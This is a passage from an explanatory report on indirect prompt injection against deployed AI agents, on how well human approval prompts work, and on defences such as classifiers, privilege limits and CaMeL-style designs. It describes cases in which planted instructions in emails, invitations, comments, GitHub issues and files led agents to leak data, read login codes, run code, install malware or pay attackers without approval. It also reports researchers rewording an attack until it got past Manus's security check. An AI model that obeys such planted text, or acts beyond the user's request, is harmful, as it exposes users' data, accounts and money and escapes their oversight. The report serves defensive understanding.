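The number of actions that run without review could matter more than the reviewer's skill. If half of the 20 harmful actions triggered no review, ten would run however good the reviewer was. Of the ten that were reviewed, Anthropic's testers would let through about nine, making 19 in total, and the classifier would let through one, making 11.

An attacker may also need only one success. If the classifier had an independent 89% chance of stopping each of the 20 commands, the chance that at least one got through would still be about 90%. For a clerk who meets a single malicious invoice, the chance of harm with the same figures is 2% without review, 1.7% with human approval, and 0.2% with the classifier.

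### Asking less often

The problem might be that agents ask for approval too often on minor actions. Claude Code can present a plan before it starts work, and Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of these plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests, so people evidently do read some of what an agent shows them.

But the 39% doesn't measure how often people would catch an attack. A developer may reject a plan because it is too complicated or they have thought of something better. A user approving a plan also can't see an instruction that the agent hasn't read yet, such as one on a malicious page it opens halfway through the task. The plan could still help later, since an action that departs from it is easier to recognise as odd.

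People also say they pay more attention when the stakes are higher. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 76.6% said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 63.6% said the same of unexpected requests. People might make better decisions if a system requested approval only for such actions.

Yan (2026) studied a similar question in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* In her experiment, 113 people who did not work in software supervised a simulated assistant that took 18 actions during a day. Seven of these went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying an airport lounge pass or reading private messages. One group had to approve every action and blocked 59.6% of the unwanted ones. For a second group, a model automatically allowed eight routine actions. This group reviewed the other ten,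 which included all seven unwanted actions, and blocked 53.9% of the unwanted ones.

Cutting the prompts from 18 to 10 therefore brought no improvement, even though most of the remaining prompts were about unwanted actions. A third group wrote their own rules in advance, choosing whether to allow, forbid or be asked about each type of action. They chose to be asked in 114 of 140 rules, then approved two thirds of the unwanted actions they were asked about.

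The experiment took participants about 11 minutes on average, which is probably too short for approval fatigue to set in, so it can't show whether asking less often would help someone who has used an agent for months. The unrequested actions also weren't attacks, and some participants may have welcomed them. Participants did distinguish between these actions, though they still allowed many of them. In the group asked to approve every action, 88% allowed a call to the airport to confirm a flight, but only 21% allowed a public post about the user's travels.

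Approval prompts may work better if they are rare, but the supervisor also needs something to check them against, such as the history that helped Hossain and colleagues' volunteers. Similarly, Wu and colleagues found that developers who inspected the exact changes an agent had made to their code were less likely to approve four types of sensitive action without close review, although these developers may simply have been more careful.

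Approving a stream of commands is a poor substitute for seeing the instruction. In Anthropic's test, it stopped about one in seven clearly dangerous commands, and fewer in long sessions. A few well-designed approval prompts for serious actions might stop half or three quarters of the harmful ones, but those rates come from short experiments and may not last in everyday use.

In the accounts department, a change to a supplier's bank details would be a good place for one of these prompts, because such changes are rare and mistakes are expensive. The prompt could show the old and new account numbers and the invoice that requested the change, and the software could hold the payment until a manager has called the supplier on a number already in the records. The manager wouldn't need to notice anything suspicious about the invoice, because the supplier would know whether it had changed banks.

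## What have attacks on deployed agents shown?

Few deployed agents have had a safeguard like the manager's telephone call where they needed one. In most of the best-documented attacks since 2025, the agent completed the harmful step without asking anyone, so even a careful user had no chance to refuse it.

Most of these attacks are demonstrations in which researchers attack a real product using their own accounts or test systems. Some are real attempts against strangers, but confirmed harm is rare. Researchers tend to publish the attacks that worked, so the demonstrations show how supervision can fail but not how often it does.

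### An email to Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions by drawing on their organisation's emails, files and chat messages. Only employees can type to it, so an outsider can't attack it directly. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that an outsider could attack it indirectly by sending an employee an email. They named the attack EchoLeak and reported it privately to Microsoft.

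The employee did not have to open the email or click on anything. When they asked Copilot a question about their work, Copilot could retrieve the email together with internal documents and follow the email's instruction. As soon as the answer appeared on the employee's screen, it sent confidential information to the attacker. According to Ravia's *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (2025), the attacker could obtain anything in Copilot's context, including the chat history and retrieved files.

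An employee who opened the email would have seen what looked like an ordinary business message. Copilot's answer did not mention the email, and Reddy and Gujral (2025) note in *EchoLeak* that the leak would have looked like a broken link or image. Copilot showed no approval prompt because it was only answering a question. Displaying the answer leaked the data, so the data was already gone by the time the employee began to read.

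The attack worked on people who used Copilot normally and made no mistake. Ravia writes that, to Aim's knowledge, no user behaviour or administrator setting could have prevented it. This is slightly too strong, since an employee who never used Copilot was safe. Aim also has a commercial interest in the claim, because it sells protection against such attacks.

Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, about four months after the discovery, and customers did not have to do anything. Reddy and Gujral report that the changes included removing certain links and images from outside messages and adding an option to keep outside messages out of Copilot's context in some situations. They call EchoLeak the first real-world exploit of its kind. It targeted a real product, but Microsoft reported no evidence that anyone had used the attack and said that it had affected no customers.

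### Calendar invitations read by Gemini

*Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025) describes similar attacks on Google's Gemini assistants, some of which had physical effects. The attacker put an instruction in an email, a shared document or a meeting invitation. When the user asked Gemini about their emails, files or meetings, Gemini read the instruction and followed it. Across 14 scenarios, the researchers got Gemini to delete calendar events, reveal the user's location, stream video of the user through Zoom, and open the windows and switch on the boiler in a home with connected appliances. They ran all the demonstrations on their own accounts.

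The instruction could be in the subject of the invitation, where the user could have read it, but people ask an assistant about their meetings so that they don't have to look through the calendar themselves. Some of the effects, such as an open window, were easy to notice, but only after they had happened, and the user would have had little reason to connect the window with an invitation.

Nassi and colleagues told Google about the attacks in February 2025. Before they published, Google added more confirmations for sensitive actions, stricter handling of links, and better detection of injected instructions. Confirmations should work well against some of these attacks. A request to open the windows makes no sense after a question about meetings, and the user can refuse it without knowing about the invitation. A request to delete a calendar event would be harder to judge, because the user might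 assume Gemini had found a duplicate.

Nassi and colleagues rated 73% of the threats they analysed as a high to critical risk. They combined the harm an attack could do with a score for how practical it was, which is the average of six ratings from 0 to 3. Suppose an attack needs only a laptop (3) and little expertise (3), works at any time (3), requires the victim's email address (2), takes less than a day to prepare (3), and starts when the user asks an everyday question (2). Its score is:

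*(3 + 3 + 3 + 2 + 3 + 2) ÷ 6 ≈ 2.7*

Any value of 2.4 or higher counts as "very likely". The label therefore describes how easy an attack is, not how often criminals carry it out. Nassi and colleagues estimated that countermeasures could reduce the risks to between very low and medium.

### A comment read by the Comet browser

Comet is a web browser with a built-in agent, made by the company Perplexity. *Agentic Browser Security*, by Chaikin and Sahib, describes a July 2025 demonstration in which a user opened a Reddit discussion and clicked a button to summarise the page. One comment contained an instruction that was hidden until a reader chose to reveal it. Comet's agent followed the instruction. It found the user's email address in their Perplexity account, requested a login code, opened the user's Gmail to read the code, and posted the address and code as a reply to the comment. The attacker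 could then take over the Perplexity account.

Supervision was more likely to stop this attack than EchoLeak, because the user was probably still at the screen. Opening a mailbox is a plainly odd response to a request to summarise a discussion, and an attentive user might have stopped the task, as people supervising Operator often did when it surprised them. But the user would have had to react before Comet posted the code, and Comet did not wait for further input. Chaikin and Sahib did not test whether people could react in time.

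The attack also got past a check that normally depends on a person. A login code sent by email protects an account because only the owner should be able to read it. Comet's agent worked in the owner's browser, which was already logged in to Gmail, so it could read the code too.

Perplexity's first fix, released within two days, was incomplete. Tests on 13 August suggested that the flaw was gone, and Chaikin and Sahib published their findings a week later. They then discovered that Perplexity had still not fully fixed it. Both work for Brave, which makes a competing browser and was developing its own agent, so they had an interest in the result, but Perplexity acknowledged the flaw.

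Chaikin and Sahib's follow-up, *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots*, describes indirect injection as a systemic problem for AI browsers. It also weakens the argument that people can supervise an agent better when it works from screenshots, because the model can pick up text that a person looking at the same image can't see.

Researchers have continued to find such flaws in newer products. In July 2026, four research teams broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days, as Constantin reports in *AI agent security* (2026). One target was Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser agent.

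### Late warnings from Manus

Manus is an agent that can connect to its owner's Gmail account and run code on a remote computer. In a demonstration reported in October 2026, security researchers at Salt Labs emailed an instruction to an account that Manus could read. At first, Manus identified the instruction as malicious and told the owner. According to TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email*, the researchers concluded that Manus had been trying to follow the instruction until a security mechanism interrupted it.

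They then tried other versions until one got past the mechanism. Manus ran the code from the email and warned the owner afterwards. The code was harmless, so the test showed that an outsider's email could get the agent to run a program in its environment, but not that it could steal the owner's data.

The owner received a warning in both tests, but only after the software had stopped the attack in the first and the code had run in the second, so the owner's response did not affect either outcome. A late warning still lets the owner disconnect the mailbox and check for damage, but a real attacker might need only a few seconds. Salt Labs reported the flaw through Meta's bug bounty programme, and the exploit no longer works.

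Manus had also acted without approval in an earlier demonstration, from 2025. Embrace The Red's *How Prompt Injection Exposes Manus' VS Code Server to the Internet* shows how an instruction in untrusted content got the agent to open its own development environment to the internet and send the address and password to an attacker. The tool that exposed the environment did not require a person's approval, so an owner would have had no chance to refuse.

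### The unauthorised Cline release

The clearest case of actual harm involves Cline, a popular coding tool. Its developers used an agent to sort issues, the bug reports and requests that people submit on GitHub, a code-sharing website. As SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* explains, anyone with a GitHub account could start the agent by opening an issue. The agent could run commands and edit files, and an instruction in the issue's title could direct it.

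Khan (2026), in *Clinejection*, reported that the flaw existed from 21 December 2025 to 9 February 2026 and could have given an attacker the credentials that Cline used to publish its software. Khan confirmed the injection on a copy of Cline's code and tried to warn the company privately. According to the timeline in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, Cline ignored a last email on 7 February. Khan published the findings two days later. Cline fixed the flaw within about half an hour and deleted the automated process that ran the agent.

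On 17 February, someone published a version of Cline that also installed OpenClaw on the user's computer. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) confirms that the release was unauthorised. It stayed available for about eight hours, and *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) reports about 4,000 downloads. The title may overstate the number of affected computers, because automated systems also download software and one developer may download the same version several times.

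Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) states that the attacker exploited the flaw Khan had found. Cline had removed the vulnerable agent eight days before the release, so if the attacker used that flaw, they must have obtained a credential earlier that still worked on 17 February. The timeline supports this, because it lists test issues an attacker had opened by the end of January, before Khan's findings were public. However, one of the reports collected by the AI Incident Database describes the technical route as only suspected. We can be sure that the release was unauthorised and installed unwanted software, but prompt injection was probably, not certainly, involved.

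At Cline, a new issue started the agent automatically. The issue's title was public, but the developers had no chance to read it before the agent did. By the time anyone noticed a problem, the attacker could already have taken the credentials.

The people who installed the update were even further from the attack. They saw a new version of a tool they already used, published in the usual place. They did not run the agent that read the issue and had no reason to know it existed, so supervising their own agents more closely would not have helped.

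### A public bot under direct attack

The Cline agent would start work for anyone, much like a public chatbot. By contrast, the people who hijacked the Twitter bot in 2022 typed their instructions to it directly. The bot replied automatically, so its operators could not stop the first embarrassing reply. But the instructions and replies were both public, so anyone who read them together could see what had gone wrong.

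A company in that position can switch the bot off as soon as someone complains, but an employee whose assistant has leaked a file may never find out. The Twitter bot could also do little except post messages, so the harm was mostly embarrassment.

Indirect attacks can also reach more people for the same effort. Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Promptware Kill Chain* that a single altered source can affect every user whose application retrieves it. Each user has to notice the attack separately. If one user stops their agent, the others are no safer unless that user also reports the source to someone who can remove it or warn them.

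### A file in the Downloads folder

Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (October 2026) reported an attempted attack on a real user's computer. Developers often leave a text file in a project folder with standing instructions for a coding agent. The company Forever Security found such a file in a customer's Downloads folder, containing instructions for OpenAI's Codex to install a malicious software package. Forever's software stopped the attack before it did any damage.

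Nobody knows how the file got into the Downloads folder, but TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware* reports that the researchers suspect a compromised website. A website can save a file there without the user's approval.

The customer could have opened the file but would have needed a reason to, and it looked like an ordinary set of engineering guidelines. It was also 13 kilobytes long, or roughly 2,000 words of plain text, which would take eight or nine minutes to check at the reading speed used earlier.

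Forever states, "Defenses built around a human break when an agent takes the human's place". For example, operating systems ask the user before running a program downloaded from the internet, but not before opening a text file, because text was harmless until agents began to act on it. The check still exists, but an attacker can now avoid it with a text file.

In the researchers' own tests, Codex followed the file's instructions in more than 90% of attempts. It first changed its settings, which apply to every project on the computer, and then installed the package. A user who later opened a different project would therefore start a compromised agent, even without opening the Downloads folder.

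Claude Code was harder to attack. The researchers wrote a different file for it, and in about half of the tests, this file got it to send its requests, including the user's login token, through an attacker's server. With a captured token, the researchers could take over the account. Claude Code normally asks the user to approve a settings change like this, so they may have a chance to refuse.

Trajectory Labs found much lower rates for both companies' agents, but it tried many scenarios, while the files in Forever's tests targeted one weakness. Agents are also supposed to follow instruction files, so a malicious instruction is harder for a model to recognize there than in an email. Forever sells protection against these attacks and ran the tests itself, so independent researchers would need to repeat the tests before anyone relied on the exact percentages.

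The researchers do not expect OpenAI or Anthropic to release a fix, because the agents are working as designed.

### Web pages aimed at agents that can pay

In July 2026, the security company Zscaler described two campaigns that had a clear criminal purpose, unlike most of the instructions in the web survey by Khodayari and colleagues. Mascellino (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, reports that the attackers in both campaigns raised their sites in search results and put instructions in parts of the page that a person would not see.

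One site imitated the documentation for a software library. It told coding agents that they had to buy a $3 licence key to fix an error, and directed the payment to the attacker's cryptocurrency wallet. Zscaler ran its own agent on the site with 26 models, and four, including versions of Meta's Llama and Google's Gemini, made the payment.

No supervisor took part in this test, but one might easily have approved the payment, since developers buy licence keys and $3 is too little for most people to investigate. The site also tried to cheat human developers, which suggests that its owners expected the story to convince people as well as models. A spending limit for unapproved payments might not have helped either, because a department that lets its agent spend any money would probably allow $3.

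The other site imitated DeBank, a service that tracks cryptocurrency holdings, and included instructions for agents to treat it as the official site. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 classified it as legitimate when they had nothing to compare it with. When Zscaler also gave the models the real site for comparison, none of them was fooled, even without help from a supervisor.

*Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026), published in August 2026, a month after Zscaler's report, says that criminals are also building tools for such attacks. This is evidence that criminals expect to profit from the attacks, but it does not show that they have used the tools successfully.

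### Known losses

Confirmed losses from indirect injection remain few compared with the number of demonstrations. Of these indirect attacks, only the Cline release is known to have harmed anyone, and an injection probably caused it, though this is unconfirmed. Zscaler does not identify anyone who paid for the false licence key.

Brodt and colleagues reviewed 36 prominent studies and real incidents and divided a full attack into seven stages, from getting an instruction into the context to achieving the attacker's goal. In their abstract, they report that at least 21 of the attacks passed through four or more stages, but in their introduction they put the number at 15 or more. Either figure suggests that attacks have become more elaborate, but the review mixes demonstrations with real incidents, so neither measures how many people have been harmed.

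Known losses may be few partly because developers often fix flaws before criminals learn of them. Microsoft and Google both had months to work on their products before the researchers published. Some attacks also fail because the models don't comply, as happened with 22 of the 26 on the site with the false licence key.

But victims may also fail to notice. The Cline release was unusually easy to discover because the attacker published it openly and thousands of people downloaded it. If a leak looks like a broken image, or an attack adds a $3 charge to a company account, the victim has little to report. The cases we know about are probably the conspicuous ones, so their small number is only weak evidence that quieter attacks are rare.

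The number of people exposed is also growing. TechRadar cites a 2026 report by Menlo in which 36% of consumers had given agents access to their email, 27% to their calendars and 20% to their financial accounts. The demonstrated attacks on Copilot, Gemini and Manus all began with an email or an invitation, which any stranger can send.

### Where supervision failed

The table lists what happened at each of the four points where a supervisor might have caught the attack. "Harmless" means the user's own request contained nothing wrong, so checking it would not have helped. The attack on the Twitter bot is the only direct one, and there the attacker was the person who could check the request before sending it.

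| Case | Evidence | Typed request | Content the model read | Proposed action | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak in Copilot | Demonstration | Harmless | Looked like a business email | No approval prompt | Displaying it sent the data |
| Gemini invitations | Demonstration | Harmless | Visible but easy to overlook | Confirmation missing or ineffective | Too late |
| Comet | Demonstration | Harmless | Out of sight unless the reader revealed it | No approval prompt | Too late |
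| Manus (Salt Labs) | Demonstration | Harmless | Disguised in an email | Code ran without approval | Warning came too late |
| Cline | Confirmed harm, probably from an injection | None, because the issue started the agent | Public, but the agent could read it first | Ran automatically | Too late |
| Downloads folder | Attempt found in use | Harmless | Looked like engineering guidelines | Security software stopped the attack | Attack stopped earlier |
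| False licence key | Attempt found in use | Harmless | Not displayed on the page | A $3 payment could look routine | No known victim |
| Twitter bot (direct) | Confirmed misuse, mainly embarrassing | Written by the attacker | Same text as the request | Bot replied without approval | Public, but too late to prevent |

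## What reduces the risk when supervision does not?

In nearly all of these cases, the outcome depended on whether the model followed the embedded instruction and on what the software allowed it to do. Developers can influence both without relying on anyone to notice an attack. They can train the model to give less weight to instructions in documents, screen documents before the model reads them, and limit what the agent can do afterwards. All of these safeguards have drawbacks, and the strictest ones stop the agent from completing many ordinary tasks.

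### Training models to rank instructions by source

Developers can train a model to identify the source of each instruction from the labels in its context and follow the higher-ranked source when two instructions conflict. The usual order is the developer first, then the user, then anything a tool returns. One training example might contain the developer's rule against changing bank details and a document with an instruction to change them. Training rewards the model for following the rule, which makes it more likely to do so with documents that were not in its training data. Other examples need to contain harmless requests, because otherwise the model could get the reward by refusing everything.

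OpenAI has published results for this kind of training on GPT-5 Mini. The model's score on conflicts between developer and user instructions rose from 0.83 to 0.95. Its results in science and mathematics did not fall, but its win rate in chat comparisons with an older model dropped from 71% to 66%. That is a small loss for an agent that handles payments, but it might matter more to a company that sells a chatbot.

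OpenAI now also trains its models against GPT-Red, a model it built to invent attacks. But training on more attacks doesn't necessarily make a model more resistant. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers ran two automated attack tools against a small model, then retrained it separately on each tool's successful attacks. One tool supplied 7,132 attacks and the other 4,282. The researchers then tried three new attacks on 40 tasks. At its worst, the model trained on the larger collection followed the attacker in 19 tasks, compared with 11 for the model trained on the smaller one.

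The researchers think the larger collection mostly repeated a few techniques in different words. They tested only forty tasks and picked ones already known to be vulnerable, but they saw the same pattern in three of the four setups. When they rewarded the attack tool for finding new techniques and trained the agent to check each action against the user's request, standard attacks succeeded less than 0.5% of the time. Attackers who kept rewriting their text for about 250 attempts still got through in up to 10% of the vulnerable tasks.

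### Attack success rates in 2026

Developers publish their own test results in system cards, the safety documents that accompany new models. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026), Astra failed to resist 0.01% of direct attacks and 0.21% of indirect ones. The failure rates for Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, were about 0.05% for direct attacks and 3.77% for indirect ones, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*.

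Astra therefore failed about 20 times as often against indirect attacks as against direct ones. This ratio is rough because the two tests used different attacks, but in the DTap study, direct attacks usually succeeded more often than indirect ones. OpenAI ran both tests with GPT-Red and trained Astra with the same approach, so the high scores partly measure how well Astra learned to resist one particular attacker.

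Gray Swan's benchmark of indirect attacks allows a comparison between companies. It gives an attacker up to 15 attempts at each scenario, and the model fails if any attempt succeeds. *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the figures that Anthropic published with Claude Opus 5 in July. In December, Gray Swan (2026) launched a public tracker with results for newer models, and iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports some of those results.

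| Model | Who published the figure | Attack success rate within 15 attempts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 5.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 2.0 |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | Anthropic | 16.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Anthropic | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 27.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 8.5 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | Gray Swan | 2.3 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL (Nvidia) | Gray Swan | 94.3 |

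OpenAI's figure for GPT-5.6 Sol is seven percentage points higher than Anthropic's, so the companies probably used different versions or settings of the benchmark. The gap between 2.0% and 2.3% is therefore not meaningful, but differences in the benchmark can't explain the much larger gap between either figure and 94.3%. Nemotron is an open model, which anyone can download and run. A company that builds an agent on an open model can't assume that it resists injection as well as the leading commercial models do. Gray Swan pays for the tracker itself and controls what it publishes, but it also sells private evaluations to AI companies.

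OpenAI's version of this test used 1,810 attacks that people had written for competitions held up to April 2026, months before Astra's release, so the attackers could not adapt to the model. An attacker who can study Astra and learn from each failure should have a success rate above 8.5%.

Persistence helps even without much adaptation. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports success rates on an older Gray Swan benchmark of 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten, and 63% for 100. If attempts were independent, a 4.7% chance of success would grow as follows:

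*after 10 attempts: 1 − (1 − 0.047)¹⁰ ≈ 38%*

*after 100 attempts: 1 − (1 − 0.047)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99%*

The measured rates rise more slowly, presumably because a model that resists several attacks in one scenario tends to resist the next one in that scenario. Some tasks are hard to attack however long someone tries, while others are easy to attack.

The attack success rate also depends on the environment the agent works in. VentureBeat reported that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, resisted every attack in a coding environment over 200 attempts. When the same model operated a graphical interface, the first attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. Opus 5 seems much more resistant. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios when the model ran in Anthropic's own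 software.

### Screening content before the model reads it

A classifier is a smaller model that scores each incoming document on how likely it is to contain an injection. If the score is too high, the software can discard the document or warn the agent. Some companies also mark untrusted text so that the main model can distinguish it from instructions, a technique Microsoft calls spotlighting. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* reports that Microsoft combines this with a detection product called Prompt Shields.

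Added safeguards of this kind can make a large difference. Anthropic's *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use* describes tests in which an adaptive automated attacker had 100 attempts in each environment. Without safeguards, 8.0% of the attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic's original safeguards lowered this only to 7.6%, but an improved set lowered it to 1.4%. Attacks still often succeeded in the harder setting VentureBeat described, where safeguards reduced the success rate after 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%.

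A classifier can also stop the agent from doing its job. Help Net Security reports a test in which an agent protected by Prompt Guard, Meta's detector, finished only 16.19% of its users' tasks while under attack. Prompt Guard blocked the attacks well, but it did so by discarding whole emails and documents, including information the agent needed. An attacker who only wanted to disrupt the accounts department might therefore succeed even if the injected instructions were blocked.

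False alarms are a problem even when nobody is attacking. Suppose one invoice in 10,000 is malicious, and a classifier catches 90% of malicious invoices but also flags 1% of honest ones. For every 10,000 invoices, it would flag about 100 honest ones and probably the malicious one. If the software discarded every flagged invoice, about 100 honest suppliers would wait for their money. If it sent the flagged invoices to the clerk instead, the clerk would have to find one bad invoice among about 100 good ones, the kind of task people did badly in the experiments on supervision.

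In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), David C warns against filters that look for known phrases. An attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways and keep trying until one version passes. David C also advises companies to be wary of any product that claims to stop prompt injection altogether.

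### Limiting what the agent can do

Some attacks will get past both the classifier and the model's training, so the risk also depends on what a hijacked agent can do. Under the principle of least privilege, a program has only the permissions its task requires. The invoice agent has to read the mailbox, but it may not need to send email. It has to prepare payments, but the department could keep changes to bank details in a separate system that only managers can use. A malicious invoice then couldn't redirect a payment even if the agent followed its instructions, but a manager would have to enter the occasional genuine change by hand.

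In 2025, Simon Willison used the term "lethal trifecta" for the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send information externally. An attacker can make an agent with all three steal data, and removing any one prevents this. Copilot had all three when the EchoLeak attack worked, because it could read internal files, it retrieved an outsider's email, and its answers sent data out as soon as they were displayed.

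The invoice agent also has the lethal trifecta if it can reply to suppliers. An attacker could put instructions in an invoice telling the agent to find competitors' contracts in the mailbox and send copies. The department can prevent this theft by removing the agent's ability to send anything. But the agent could still pay the attacker, which the trifecta doesn't cover because it is a test only for data theft.

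Meta's "Agents Rule of Two", also from 2025, covers a wider range of harm. It allows an agent no more than two of these abilities in one session: processing untrusted input, accessing private data or sensitive systems, and changing things or communicating externally. If a task needs all three, the agent should not work without supervision. The invoice agent breaks the rule even when it can't send email, because it reads invoices, opens supplier records and schedules payments.

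To comply, the department could split the work between two agents. The first would read the invoices, with access to nothing else, and pass on only an order number, an amount and a due date for each. The second would match these to the department's orders and schedule the payments without reading any invoices. An attacker's instruction could not reach the second agent, because the three fields have no room for it. An honest note that half the delivery will arrive next month would not reach it either, so someone would need to handle unusual invoices separately.

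Following the Rule of Two doesn't make an agent safe. An outsider still supplies the numbers in the form and can lie about the amount. An agent with only two of the three properties can also do damage. For example, one that reads public comments and can post from the company's account could publish a false announcement without access to private data.

David C recommends a simpler principle, which came from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's level. A supplier may submit an invoice but not edit the department's records, so an agent that has just opened a supplier's invoice should not be able to edit them either.

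### Fixing the plan before the agent reads anything

An agent that loses its privileges whenever it reads an outsider's text can't do much with that text. CaMeL, a design that researchers at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, tries to keep the agent more useful. A privileged model plans tool calls without ever seeing untrusted content, which goes to a quarantined model that has no tools. Ordinary software enforces the rules between the two models.

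If the clerk types "process today's invoices", CaMeL would work roughly like this:

1. The privileged model reads the clerk's request and a description of the tools. It writes a short program that opens each attachment, extracts the order number and amount, finds the matching order, and schedules a payment to the account in the supplier's record.
2. The software runs the program. Whenever it reaches an attachment, it gives the text to the quarantined model and asks for an order number and an amount.
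3. The quarantined model returns these values, and the software labels each one with the attachment it came from. The privileged model never sees the attachment's text.
4. Before each tool call, the software checks the labels against the department's policy. The policy might allow a payment only if the amount matches an order and the account number comes from a record that a manager has confirmed.

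Even if the malicious invoice completely manipulates the quarantined model, that model can only return an order number and an amount. The program has no step that edits a supplier's record, and the invoice can't add one because the privileged model wrote the program before anyone opened the invoice.

The attack would be harder to stop if the clerk typed "process today's invoices and update any supplier details that have changed". The program would then include a step that edits records, and the new account number would have to come from an invoice. Fixing the plan in advance wouldn't help, but the labels would. They would show that the account number came from an attachment and not from a manager, so the software would refuse the edit or ask for approval. Microsoft's FIDES, which PYMNTS also describes, controls the flow of information in a similar way.

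The protection is only as good as the policy, and attackers can still influence choices that the program leaves open. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (Seip, Markovinović and Hein, 2026) points out that manipulating a single yes-or-no answer can be enough. If the program pays urgent invoices immediately and holds the others for a weekly review, an attacker only has to get the quarantined model to label the invoice urgent.

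CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo, a public set of everyday agent tasks, compared with 84% for an agent with no such protection. A loss of seven percentage points seems acceptable for most businesses, but these tasks used structured tools, which return an email or a database record as a separate item that is easy to label.

### Agents that work from the screen

Labelling is much harder for an agent that uses a mouse and keyboard, because one screenshot can contain a website's own buttons next to a stranger's comment. CaMeL-CUA, a version of CaMeL for such agents, deals with this by hiding the screen from the privileged model. Seip and colleagues' alternative, SA-CUA, covers the whole screenshot and then uncovers only the parts that outsiders can't alter. It identifies those parts by applying fixed rules to the accessibility tree, the description of the screen that an operating system provides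 for screen readers.

SA-CUA can also use information from the covered parts without asking the user. Suppose the agent needs the name of a software package and finds one in a forum post. The privileged model first works out from trusted sources what the name should be, without seeing the post. The software then checks whether the two names match. An attacker who posts a false name can make the check fail, but can't use persuasive text to get that name accepted.

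Seip and colleagues compared the designs on several sets of tasks. In one, the attacker's instruction claimed to be a necessary part of the user's task. In another, the attacker replaced information the task needed, such as a colleague's email address, with false information of the same kind. The table gives the results, in percentages, with Qwen3.8-27B as the main model.

| | Unprotected agent | CaMeL-CUA | SA-CUA |
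|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeeded, false step in the task | 46.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Tasks completed during those attacks | 95.4 | 18.5 | 86.2 |
| Attacks that succeeded, false information | 43.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Tasks completed during those attacks | 53.4 | 18.8 | 50.9 |
| Harmless website tasks completed, no attack | 90.9 | 9.1 | 50.5 |

Both protected designs stopped every attack, but CaMeL-CUA could complete hardly any tasks. SA-CUA did nearly as well as the unprotected agent while under attack, but completed little more than half as many of the harmless website tasks. Many of those tasks required the agent to act on information it could not independently check. Seip and colleagues give the example of finding and buying a laptop in a certain condition when only the seller describes that condition. In a test with another model, SA-CUA also processed 7.5 times as much text and image data as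 the unprotected agent, which makes it slower and more expensive to run.

The zeros depend on some assumptions. Seip and colleagues excluded attacks that compromise a trusted website, and they treated GitHub as a reliable reference although outsiders can publish there. SA-CUA also doesn't protect confidentiality, so the agent could still reveal private information in a public post.

The researchers also tried ten of their harder attacks on Anthropic's models, which ran with Anthropic's usual safeguards but without SA-CUA. Claude Sonnet 5 fell for two, both from an email address that closely resembled a colleague's. Claude Opus 5 resisted all ten and completed every task, so on these tasks a well-trained model was as safe as the strict design without being less useful. But ten attacks is a very small sample, and a model that failed 26% of the time would still have about a one in twenty chance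 of resisting them all.

### Can training solve the problem?

David C argues that prompt injection probably can't be eliminated the way SQL injection can. Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection because a database treats commands and data separately. A language model has no built-in distinction between instructions and data. It only predicts the next token, a small piece of text, from all the text so far. Training, marking and screening are attempts to add that distinction. David C therefore calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning an assistant whose authority an outsider can always find some way to misuse.

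On this view, developers should expect some attacks to succeed and design the rest of the system to limit the damage. If a business can't tolerate the remaining risk, David C says, the task may not be a good use of a language model. This is urgent because of what happened with SQL injection, where companies built websites around databases long before most had protected themselves, and safer defaults became normal only after about a decade of breaches.

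The best reply is that attack success rates are falling. Opus 5 and Astra each had a success rate within 15 attempts roughly two thirds lower than that of a model from earlier the same year. Nobody can promise a rate of zero because there is no built-in boundary, but we can't infer from this how close to zero training can get. David C also wrote before any of these models existed.

Anthropic called prompt injection "far from a solved problem" when it released Opus 4.5, and The Decoder notes that OpenAI admitted in December 2025 that it may never be fully solved. The security company PromptArmor says in *FrontierBreach* that its benchmark still produces successful attacks on every provider's leading models, including Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, which had one of the lowest attack success rates in Gray Swan's tracker. PromptArmor has a commercial reason to emphasise such failures, but one working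 attack is enough to show that the rate isn't zero.

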